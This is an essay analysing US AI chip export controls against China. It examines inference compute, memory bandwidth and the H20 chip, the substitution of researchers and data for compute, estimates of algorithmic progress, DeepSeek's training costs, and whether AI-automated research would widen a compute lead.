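Longer reasoning is a particularly poor substitute for training compute on hard tasks. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional reasoning token. On an easier test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained at least as much as the larger one.

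AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network is harder still. AISI reports that with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. When McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 100 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving before it reached the limit, apparently because the remaining steps were beyond its ability. A follower with a model in that position can't make up for the missing capability by using more inference compute.

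### A tenth of the chips, a tenth of the users

Using more compute to serve more people brings much steadier returns. Epoch AI reasons that a developer with twice the inference compute can run twice as many copies of a model and get twice the output. If two countries have equally good and efficient models, but one has a tenth of the inference chips, that country can serve about a tenth as many users or run about a tenth as many agents. Benchmarks don't measure this difference because they test one copy of a model on one task at a time.

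Lennart Heim bases his case for export controls on this kind of advantage. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year and argued that this would not mean the controls had failed. He compares chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but it can't make it in large numbers, try out many other products or spread its fixed costs over large sales. Similarly, a country with few chips can gather enough for one training run but will have fewer leading companies, fewer experiments and less AI in use across its economy.

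Heim describes AI systems as virtual employees and says the United States can employ proportionally more of them than China because it has "roughly 10 times" as much compute. His chart shows the United States with 77% of total compute and China with 12%, a ratio of about six, but his argument holds at either ratio.

A shortage of inference compute probably reduces the economic benefit of AI proportionally less than it reduces the number of tasks completed. A country that can complete only a tenth as many tasks will presumably start with the most valuable ones, so it keeps more than a tenth of the benefit. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much more, and they expect the answer to vary by field.

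A government can also put its own needs first. If the Chinese military wanted a model to analyse intelligence reports, it could take the chips from companies that serve consumers. Heim's argument is therefore stronger for economic competition than for the military uses that BIS cited as a reason for the controls. The exceptions are military uses that need an enormous amount of inference, such as attacking many computer networks at once.

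### Do low Chinese prices refute Heim?

Chinese companies don't look short of inference compute, judging by what they charge and how much people use their models. In July 2026, Anthropic's price for output from Claude Opus 4.8 was 13 times Z.AI's price for GLM-5.2. Nearly half of the tokens that American companies bought through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, came from Chinese models, up from about 11% at the start of the year, according to The Daily Upside's *Moonshot, Alibaba Train Spotlight on AI’s Affordability*. China's daily use reached about 500 trillion tokens in June, nearly four times the level six months earlier, according to a Chinese research academy's report described in Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026).

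But a low price doesn't mean that a company can supply as much as customers want, and several companies have begun to ration what they have:

- Tencent's cloud business raised the prices of its main models by more than 430% in March 2026, and ByteDance doubled the price of its Doubao model in June, according to The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China*. An analyst at the research firm IDC attributed cloud companies' price changes to supply shortages.
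- DeepSeek began to charge double for its V4 model during Beijing's working hours in July, according to iXBT's *Зафиксирован слом модели ценообразования на рынке КНР* (2026).
- In November, DeepSeek limited how much free users could do each day because it lacked chips and data centres, as OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports.

A company with idle chips has little reason to do any of these things. Chinese services were also slower than foreign ones, averaging 78 tokens per second against 113 in August 2026, according to World Journal's *詞元均價上漲九成 中國AI大模型服務 揮別價格戰* (2026). The article also says demand for advanced models has outrun the supply of computing power.

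The OpenRouter figures are weak evidence about China's chips. Anyone can download an open model and run it, so some of those tokens may come from American data centres. OpenRouter is also small. Its customers used 59 trillion tokens from DeepSeek's most popular model in one week of November, less than 2% of China's weekly use in June.

The signs of rationing also do not prove that export controls caused the shortage. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than inference capacity worldwide, so American companies faced similar pressure. Chinese use almost quadrupled in half a year despite the controls.

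More efficient models could explain part of that growth. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max uses almost half as many tokens per attempt as its predecessor on tests of agents, according to OhmyNews, so the same chips can serve nearly twice as many customers. Somala calculates in *Ban the H20* that a country with one-fifteenth of its rival's hardware but 30 times the efficiency could run twice as much inference.

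Somala's calculation depends on an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 was about 27 times cheaper to run than OpenAI's o1. That estimate compares just two models, and such an advantage is unlikely to last. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly over time, as Epoch AI notes. American companies can use the same savings to serve more customers on their larger stock of chips.

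On balance, the evidence fits Heim's argument, but it doesn't show how large the difference in volume is. Total token counts wouldn't settle that, because a token from a small model takes much less compute than one from a large model. A better test would compare how much useful work AI systems do in each country.

### Customers and training compete for the same chips

The inference compute that developers use to generate training data doesn't show up in sales or token prices. Besides running RL, a developer can let a model reason at length about many problems, keep the best answers and train the next model to produce them more directly. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for repeating this cycle are in place, partly because the cost of running one set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has been falling about 73-fold a year. His data don't show whether companies are repeating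 it.

A company with few chips has to choose between serving today's customers and improving its next model. Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI, so it can do much more of both. Releasing a model's weights helps a little, because other companies can then serve customers on their own chips, but the developer may lose revenue that would have paid for more compute.

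Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences for policy depend on how developers use extra inference. If they use it mainly to improve answers for customers, open models become somewhat less important, because the weights are of limited use to someone who can't afford to run the model for long. If they use it mainly inside the laboratory, outsiders will see little of the growth in inference until a better model appears.

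### Why memory bandwidth matters

Processing power, the number of operations a chip can perform per second, is often a poor measure of its value for inference, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token the model generates, as in the generation step of RL. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the chip can do this.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters that take up 70 gigabytes. Somala gives the Nvidia H100's bandwidth as 3.4 terabytes per second, so reading the parameters once takes about 21 milliseconds. The calculations for one token take less than 0.1 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. If the chip serves a single user, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

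Companies reduce this waste by serving many users together, because reading the parameters once can produce a token for each user. But the chip also has to store and read a record of each user's conversation, called the key-value cache, which grows with every token and can become larger than the model itself. Long tasks therefore leave room for fewer users at a time, and memory becomes the limit again. Somala says chips typically use about 10% of their processing power when generating tokens, compared with 30–50% in training.

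### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with limits on processing power. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to McGuire. But the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, more than the H100, and its memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second is 18% higher than the H100's. That is close to the 20% advantage in peak token output that Somala reports. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote before mass production began that one of Nvidia's new chips for China would beat the H100 at inference by over 20%.

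Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China, according to an estimate that Somala cites. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies later had orders for another 1.3 million. A million H20s have the processing power of fewer than 170,000 H200s, but they can generate tokens as fast as almost 1.2 million H100s when memory is the limit. A shipment of H20s can therefore have little effect on the compute ratio for pretraining but a large effect on the ratio for inference.

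### What this means for the design of controls

A control based only on processing power encourages chip designers to cut processing power and keep the memory fast, so it restricts pretraining more than inference or RL. The US government closed this gap in April 2025, when it required licences for Nvidia chips with bandwidth similar to the H20's, according to RTHK's *Nvidia set back by new US ban on H20 chip* (2025). Nvidia expected the change to cost it $5.5 billion that quarter.

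The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review only for chips with total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and processing performance below 21,000 on the BIS scale. The H200 is within both limits. Limits on the right quantities do little to restrict inference if they are high enough to admit a chip that is better than the H20 at both training and inference.

Bandwidth alone would also be a poor basis for an export control. A chip can process all the tokens of a user's input in parallel, so reading a long document depends more on processing power than writing one does. DeepSeek's technique compresses the key-value cache by over 90%, which makes short tasks depend more on processing power too. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that the ratio of processing power to bandwidth that agents need varies substantially with the task and the model's design.

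These differences affect estimates of the American lead. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the processing power of its AI chips had grown 2.6-fold. Anyone measuring only processing power would have missed more than half of the growth in agent capacity. If the newest American chips account for much of that growth, China's deficit in running agents is growing faster than its deficit in processing power.

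Controls on inference also take longer to work than controls on training. Somala estimates that a chip one generation old may still deliver 60–70% of the inference performance of a current one, so Chinese companies can keep using the A100s and H800s they bought before the rules tightened. They also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. News of America's December 2024 restrictions leaked that July, and according to RAND, Chinese firms bought enough to last several years before the restrictions took effect.

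## Can researchers, data or better algorithms replace missing chips?

A developer can replace some missing chips with more researchers, better data or more efficient methods, but the leading developer can usually do the same. These substitutes therefore help a trailing developer reach a fixed level of capability more than they help it catch up. Nobody knows how many researchers it takes to make up for a missing chip. The only estimates based on AI companies' spending range from researchers easily replacing chips to not replacing them at all.

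### Trading compute for researchers

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into an output. Here the output is research effort, the work that leads to better methods. The inputs are K, the compute available for experiments, and L, the number of researchers. A common choice is a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

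- γ is the weight of compute relative to researchers.
- σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher.
- At σ = 1 the formula turns into K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose a chip control cuts a developer's research compute but leaves its staff unchanged, and the two inputs start with equal weight (γ = 0.5).

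| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort with half the compute | Researchers needed to make up for it | Research effort with a sixteenth of the compute | Researchers needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | no number is enough | 12% | no number is enough |
| 1 | 71% | 2 times as many | 25% | 16 times as many |
| 2 | 73% | 1.7 times as many | 39% | 3.1 times as many |

When compute halves, the elasticity (σ) hardly matters, because the developer loses 27% to 33% of its research effort in every case. The weight of compute (γ) matters more, and at γ = 0.75 the loss would be 39% to 43%. The elasticity becomes important when the deficit is large or when the developer tries to make up for it by hiring researchers. At σ = 0.5, a developer with a sixteenth of its former compute could never exceed an eighth of its former research effort, even with unlimited researchers.

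Less research effort doesn't make existing models worse. It slows the improvement of methods. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe that improvement with the equation

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where A is the efficiency of a developer's methods and θ is a constant. The exponent φ captures whether ideas become easier or harder to find as methods improve, and λ captures how much effort goes to waste when many people work in parallel. In the simplest case, both exponents equal one and methods improve at a rate proportional to research effort. A developer whose methods would have become 3 times as efficient in a year then manages a factor of 2.1 to 2.2 with half the research compute, and 1.1 to 1.5 with a sixteenth. This applies only to what it discovers for itself, since it can still copy methods from others.

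### What companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI systems that do research would run short of compute, but the elasticity they estimated comes from years when people did the research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. If a company chooses its mix of inputs to minimise costs, the production function implies that

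ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

They therefore estimated σ from how much compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages, and got 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that elasticity, and with equal weights on compute and researchers, a developer could make up for a 16-fold deficit in research compute with fewer than three times as many researchers.

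This version treats a unit of compute as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. But as flagship models get larger, researchers need larger experiments to find out whether a method will work on them. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the frontier:

E = x × research compute / training compute

Here x reflects how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, x is 1,000. With this input, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity makes no sense in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

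The two versions lead to different explanations of why compute per employee rose enormously over the decade. If research depends on raw compute, companies seem to have bought more of it because it became cheaper relative to people. However, training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so the price of a single near-frontier experiment rose, and it rose faster than wages. If research depends on these experiments, companies bought the extra compute just to keep their researchers supplied with them.

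Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. The regression then tests only whether a company with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when wages rose relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this assumption could make the estimate based on experiments badly wrong.

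The estimate based on raw compute uses better data, but controlling for training compute changes it completely, which should not happen if that version were correct. The estimate also falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but an elasticity below one would make compute and researchers complements rather than substitutes.

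The effect of chip controls depends on whose frontier the experiments have to approach. If a control cuts a company's research compute and its training runs by the same factor, E stays the same, and the company can run as many experiments near its own frontier as before. But with a sixteenth of the leader's compute, it can run only a sixteenth as many near the leader's frontier. If the version based on experiments is right, a chip shortage does little to stop a company from finding methods that suit its own smaller models, but hiring more researchers can't help it find methods for much larger ones.

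Researchers also can't replace the compute needed for the final training run. A developer can have more ideas than it needs and still lack the chips to train a large model with them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats compute for experiments, compute for training and data as separate possible bottlenecks.

### Inventing a method takes few chips

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) measured how much compute past algorithmic discoveries had required. His 2025 paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists 36 pretraining techniques that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each technique, he added up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded the processing power of the hardware.

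Many of the 36 techniques took very little computation to develop by current standards. The Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at peak speed could do that in less than half a day. Nine of the techniques needed almost no computation, typically because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, which their inventors could show without training a whole model. Some of these nine still required many chips at once. ZeRO, a way of dividing a training job among chips, needed hardware about as powerful as 50 H100s.

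Barnett then considered which of the techniques researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. A cap at GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states because those states probably have enough hardware already.

That conclusion is well supported for the first step of research, showing that an idea works on a small model, but less well supported for the rest. Barnett counted only experiments reported in the papers, so he left out failed attempts and most of the later work to confirm that a technique works in large models. He also covered only pretraining techniques that became public. Because he counted every technique equally, the half that would still have been possible under a cap could account for much more or much less than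 half of the efficiency gain.

The compute needed to develop new algorithms is also growing. Among techniques that needed substantial compute, the amount used in the original experiments rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the median to reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Leading Chinese laboratories have more chips than that, but for a company whose flagship run takes 10^25 FLOP, testing just ten such ideas would use as much compute as the flagship run, and many ideas fail.

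### Some methods pay off only at scale

A method that takes little compute to invent may still need a lot of compute to be useful. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the most widely used rate of progress, estimated that better methods made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the techniques behind that gain.

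Researchers began with small Transformers and removed modern components one at a time. Most components saved less than half of the compute. Together, the changes they tested made a Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that developers used before. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7 times, so techniques that each save compute on their own can partly duplicate each other.

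To explain the rest of the 22,000-fold gain, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size. Loss fell faster with compute for the Transformers, so their advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 (both after subtracting irreducible loss). Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute in 2023, and divided the total gain as follows:

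| Change in method | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's division of compute between model size and text to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The gains in the top two rows depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as small as 20-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had credited the Transformer with only about 20% of all gains, but noted that this share would be too low if the design also made it possible to use more compute.

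This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from very small models. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the scaling exponents of LSTMs and Transformers is 25% larger or smaller than measured.

Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Barnett reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, but the findings are compatible because he measured how much compute it takes to invent a technique, while they measured how much a technique helps a developer with a given amount of compute. The Transformer, for example, took little compute to invent but was most useful to the companies with the largest training runs.

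For a Chinese laboratory, the disadvantage is smaller than the gap between 20-fold and 3,360-fold suggests, because the gain shrinks gradually as compute falls. By interpolation between those two totals, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would have gained about 1,200-fold, compared with the leader's 3,360-fold. Researchers fitted today's scaling laws to Transformers, so those laws already reflect this difference, and adding it to a 16-fold compute deficit would count it twice. Another method whose benefits grew as steeply with scale would create a further disadvantage.

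A shortage of chips may do more harm when a laboratory is choosing which ideas to pursue. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a technique with large benefits at scale may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A laboratory that can run only small tests will therefore make more wrong choices. A follower can avoid some of these mistakes by waiting to see what the leader adopts, if the leader publishes its methods or somebody leaks them.

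### How fast do methods improve?

A developer whose chip supply stopped growing would still gain effective compute as methods improved. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, largely because they measure different things.

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which MIRI calls the canonical study. It means that the pretraining compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 3 each year, based on models from 2012 to 2023. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64, according to Epoch AI. The estimate also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and Epoch AI notes that correcting this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that put the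 rate at 3 or 4, including a guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but argues that their figures describe different things.

The figure of 6 comes from Ho and colleagues, who measured capability on the scale behind the ECI instead of by performance in pretraining, so it includes some gains from post-training. They followed the most capable models at each date, excluding distilled ones. When they instead followed the models with the most efficient methods, the rate rose to 9. The uncertainty is again very large, with a plausible range of 1 to 50 across the Llama generations they used to measure returns to compute.

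The figures of 16 and 60 describe how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. For each score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, MIRI tracked the least training compute that any developer had used to reach it between 2023 and 2025. This minimum fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 57-fold, but results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. A critic suspected that the high rates were due to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute for their level of capability. Without these two models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold. It is harder to dismiss the objections that developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks and that many newer models reason for longer, which replaces training compute with inference compute.

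The next table applies each rate to a developer that has lost fifteen sixteenths of its compute and gets no more chips.

| Yearly fall in required compute | What it measures | Time until better methods make up for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Reaching a fixed level of performance in pretraining | 30 months |
| 6-fold | Reaching a fixed capability score, among the most capable models | 19 months |
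| 16-fold | Repeating what another developer has achieved (median) | 12 months |
| 60-fold | Repeating what another developer has achieved (weighted average) | 8 months |

These are the times the developer needs to regain its old level, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. The catch-up rates suit a follower that can learn from the leader's models and methods. A rate of 3 to 6 would be more appropriate for a developer that had to make its own discoveries, and even that may be too high if its compute were far below the level at which the best methods become worthwhile. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

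### Can better data replace chips?

Epoch AI doubts that new algorithms alone could produce such rates. DeepSeek released V3 almost six years after OpenAI released GPT-2, so a 10-fold yearly gain would make V3's methods a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. But the two designs are not that different. Epoch AI thinks much of the measured progress comes from better data.

More text of the same quality cannot replace missing chips, because training on it takes more compute. With a fixed amount of compute, a company can train on more text only by shrinking its model. If it already divides its compute well between parameters and text, the Chinchilla equation predicts no gain from doing so. Better text can make up for some missing chips, because the model learns more from each token.

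*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured how much newer text and newer model recipes each reduce the compute needed for training. Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text gave the same scores as the oldest with 12 times less compute, while the newest recipe reduced compute by a factor of 3.7. The two gains overlap, so the combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.

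Their largest training runs used about a fifty-millionth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and data quality may matter less in large models. A small model has little capacity to spare for low-quality text, while a large model can absorb more of it without harm. Filtering also reduces the amount of text, so a developer of a large model that filters too strictly may have to repeat what remains dozens of times. Patel and Han say this works less well than using a larger collection of lower average quality. A follower with a smaller training run needs less text, so it can filter more strictly before repetition becomes a problem. This advantage is modest for a company that also trains very large models.

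**Synthetic data.** When text runs short, developers can have a model write more, but this takes compute. If the model writing the text is the same size as the model trained on it, generating the text adds about a third to the training compute. If the writing model has ten times as many parameters, generation takes over three times as much compute as training. Generation takes even more chip time than these ratios imply because, as in RL, it leaves much of a chip's processing power idle.

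Developers use more compute per usable text when they discard poor outputs, but they can spread that compute over several models by reusing the good ones. A developer that replaces scarce text with synthetic text still needs more chips, so synthetic data helps the side that has them. The exception is distillation, in which another company's model generates the text.

Synthetic data also distorts measurements of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI notes that estimates of a model's training compute usually leave out the compute used to generate its data. A model trained on synthetic text therefore looks more efficient than it was, and researchers credit better algorithms with some gains that came from uncounted compute.

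**Proprietary data.** Better data narrows the gap only if the leader can't get it. Patel and Han used public collections, which are open to everyone. Companies also buy private data, but American companies can afford a lot of it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning tasks, and that Surge AI, a training data supplier, had over $1 billion in revenue.

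Industrial records are a more promising case for a follower. If a Chinese manufacturer has years of sensor readings from its machines, a small model trained on them might predict breakdowns better than a much larger American model that never saw them. But those readings would hardly improve the model's programming or mathematics, so such data can replace chips in particular industries without adding much to the general capability that the ECI measures.

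### Does scarcity make Chinese laboratories more efficient?

Some critics of the controls argue that a shortage of chips leads to better methods. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that plentiful compute weakens the pressure to use it well, while engineers in China have to find efficient ways to train models. On this view, the controls may speed up the progress they were meant to slow, and once China makes its own leading chips, it will have both the hardware and the efficient methods. The article makes this conditional on DeepSeek's claims about its training costs being accurate.

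The main claim is that DeepSeek trained V3, a model at roughly the level of GPT-4, for $5.6 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumes in its paper on R1, this would pay for 2.8 million hours on H800 chips. The figure covers only chip time, so it excludes salaries and data purchases. It also excludes the experiments and failed attempts that come before a successful run, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes these as a central part of AI development. If final training runs took only about 10% of DeepSeek's research and development compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the compute behind V3 cost about $56 million.

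The figure also doesn't measure how many chips DeepSeek owned. RAND reports that the company had acquired a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls. A cluster of that size supplies 88 million chip-hours a year, about 30 times as many as the V3 run used. RAND suggests that DeepSeek's efficiency may be partly due to this early supply of chips, in which case V3 partly shows what plentiful compute makes possible. Training on the H800 is also a poor test of scarcity, because RAND considers the chip equal to the H100 in performance. If BIS had left DeepSeek with only the H20, which RAND says has 6.7 times less processing power than an H100, the same run would have taken about 19 million chip-hours.

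Even taken at face value, V3 was not unusually efficient for its date. Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-4 used about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and they put R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, at 4 × 10^24. DeepSeek therefore reached GPT-4's level with about 5.5 times less compute, 21 months later. At the usual rate of 3-fold a year, the compute needed to reach that level would have fallen about sevenfold in that time. If V3 was clearly better than GPT-4, this comparison understates DeepSeek's efficiency, but not by enough to show that scarcity had changed the pace of efficiency gains. Mertens and colleagues also found no sign that Chinese developers as a group use compute more efficiently than American ones.

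A shortage of compute gives engineers a motive to save it, but also leaves them with less for the experiments that would show them how, so it may not lead to better innovation. RAND argues that if it did, start-ups with few chips would lead the field, but this argument is weak because start-ups usually lack money, staff and data as well. Barnett allows that strict limits might steer researchers towards techniques that take little compute to develop and suit smaller models. That would change the direction of research without necessarily increasing total progress.

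RAND's strongest reply is that even if scarcity produces better methods, the side with more chips can use them too. If DeepSeek publishes a technique that halves the compute a model needs, an American company can apply it to a training run 16 times as large, and the gap remains 16-fold. The gap narrows only if a Chinese developer has better methods that the leader can't copy. At the growth rates used earlier, methods twice as efficient as the leader's would shorten the developer's lag by about three months, and eliminating the lag would require methods 16 times as efficient.

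Brookings' argument is stronger when a rival only has to cross a threshold, because any extra efficiency then brings the date closer, whatever the leader does. But the controls would backfire only if the extra efficiency outweighed the lost compute. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls cut the compute Chinese companies could buy on the same budget by a factor of 1.6. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year, offsetting that cut would take about five months' worth of extra progress, which scarcity might conceivably have produced. Offsetting a 16-fold cut would take two and a half years' worth of progress that would not have happened otherwise.

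## Would AI that does AI research make a compute lead grow?

AI that does AI research would widen the capability gap between a leader and a follower with less compute, because chips would then run the researchers as well as the experiments. It would have a more limited effect on how far behind the follower is in time. Under a simple growth equation, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute can't fall more than about 21 months behind while that ratio holds, however much AI speeds up research. Within that limit, the lag depends mostly on how soon the leader's methods reach the follower.

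### When chips supply the researchers

A developer that is short of chips can try to hire more researchers. Hiring helps less once AI agents do much of the research, because agents run on chips too. Suppose two companies each employ 1,000 researchers, the leader has 16 times as many chips, and one agent does as much research as one person.

| Follower's agents | Leader's agents | Leader's total researchers divided by follower's |
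|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 8.5 |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 14.6 |

The follower's agents would probably also be worse, since they run on a weaker model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, models AI research labour as K × e^(γ × ECI), where K is the inference compute used for research and γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. A 16-fold deficit in training compute lowers a model's score by about 11 ECI points, so each chip the leader uses for research would do 5 to 27 times as much work as one of the follower's. The leader also has 16 times as many chips, so it would have 80 to 430 times as much AI research labour. This range is rough because Cunningham and colleagues derived γ from two studies of different tasks and model generations, and because distillation would improve the follower's agents.

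Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments, so a company with few chips has to choose between running more agents and testing more of their ideas. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

### When a lead widens, holds or fades

A small equation shows how these effects combine:

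g = θ × K^a × (K × A)^s × A^(−β)

- g is the yearly growth rate of A, the efficiency of a developer's methods, and θ is a constant.
- K is the developer's compute. K^a is the benefit of having more of it with a given model, since the developer can run more experiments and more agents.
- K × A is effective compute, which determines how capable the model is. The exponent s measures how much a better model speeds up research.
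- β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve.

The equation leaves out human researchers, and it assumes that the developers don't copy each other. If the leader has r times the follower's compute and its methods are q times as efficient, then

leader's g / follower's g = r^(a+s) × q^(s−β)

The leader's advantage in methods widens when this is above one, holds when it equals one, and fades when it is below one. What happens in the long run depends on whether s is larger than β:

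| | Leader has more compute, methods start equal | Leader has better methods, compute is equal |
|---|---|---|
| s is less than β | Advantage widens, then settles | Advantage fades |
| s equals β | Advantage widens without limit | Advantage holds |
| s is greater than β | Advantage widens faster and faster | Advantage widens |

Cunningham and colleagues call the case in the bottom row "self-sustaining acceleration" because progress speeds up even if the developer adds no people or chips.

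AI that does research can greatly increase the leader's advantage even when s is less than β. The advantage in methods then settles at r^((a+s)/(β−s)). With a = 0.5, β = 1 and a 16-fold compute lead, the leader's methods end up 4 times as efficient as the follower's if AI doesn't help with research (s = 0), 16 times if s is 0.25, and 256 times if s is 0.5. Reaching these levels could take many years.

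With compute growing fivefold a year, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute lags by at most 21 months whatever the value of s, provided its methods and staff are at least as good as the leader's were when the leader had that much compute. A stronger loop lets the leader achieve more in those 21 months, which widens the capability gap without lengthening the lag. The lag could exceed 21 months only if the compute ratio rose or compute growth slowed. A leader might raise the ratio by using the revenue from better models to buy more chips.

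Even a strong feedback loop takes time to have an effect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between an improvement in a model and the faster research that results. A company has to train, test and deploy a model before that model can help build the next one.

### Anthropic's argument for a lasting lead

The best-known version of the argument that a compute lead compounds is Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026). It describes better algorithms as a product of compute, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements. Anthropic expects this effect to strengthen as models do more of the research, so that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead".

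The paper then describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains an advantage by adopting them faster across its economy and armed forces.

Anthropic says it "may be possible" to secure the longer lead, but only if the United States stops Chinese companies from smuggling chips, renting them abroad and obtaining chipmaking equipment through gaps in the rules. The United States would also have to stop them from distilling American models and using those models in their own research. The paper also recommends promoting exports of American AI, though mainly to win customers.

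Anthropic's paper states the range of 12 to 24 months without deriving it, but the paper's own figures make the range plausible. It cites an estimate that tighter rules would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By the earlier lag formula, an 11-fold ratio gives a lag of 11 months if methods spread at once and 18 months if they don't spread at all. Even if methods don't spread, a 24-month lag would need a ratio of about 25. The 11-fold ratio also compares countries rather than laboratories.

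Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. Chip controls weaken competitors that charge much less, and measures against distillation protect its products. This is a reason to look for evidence from outside the company, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Huang's argument against tighter controls

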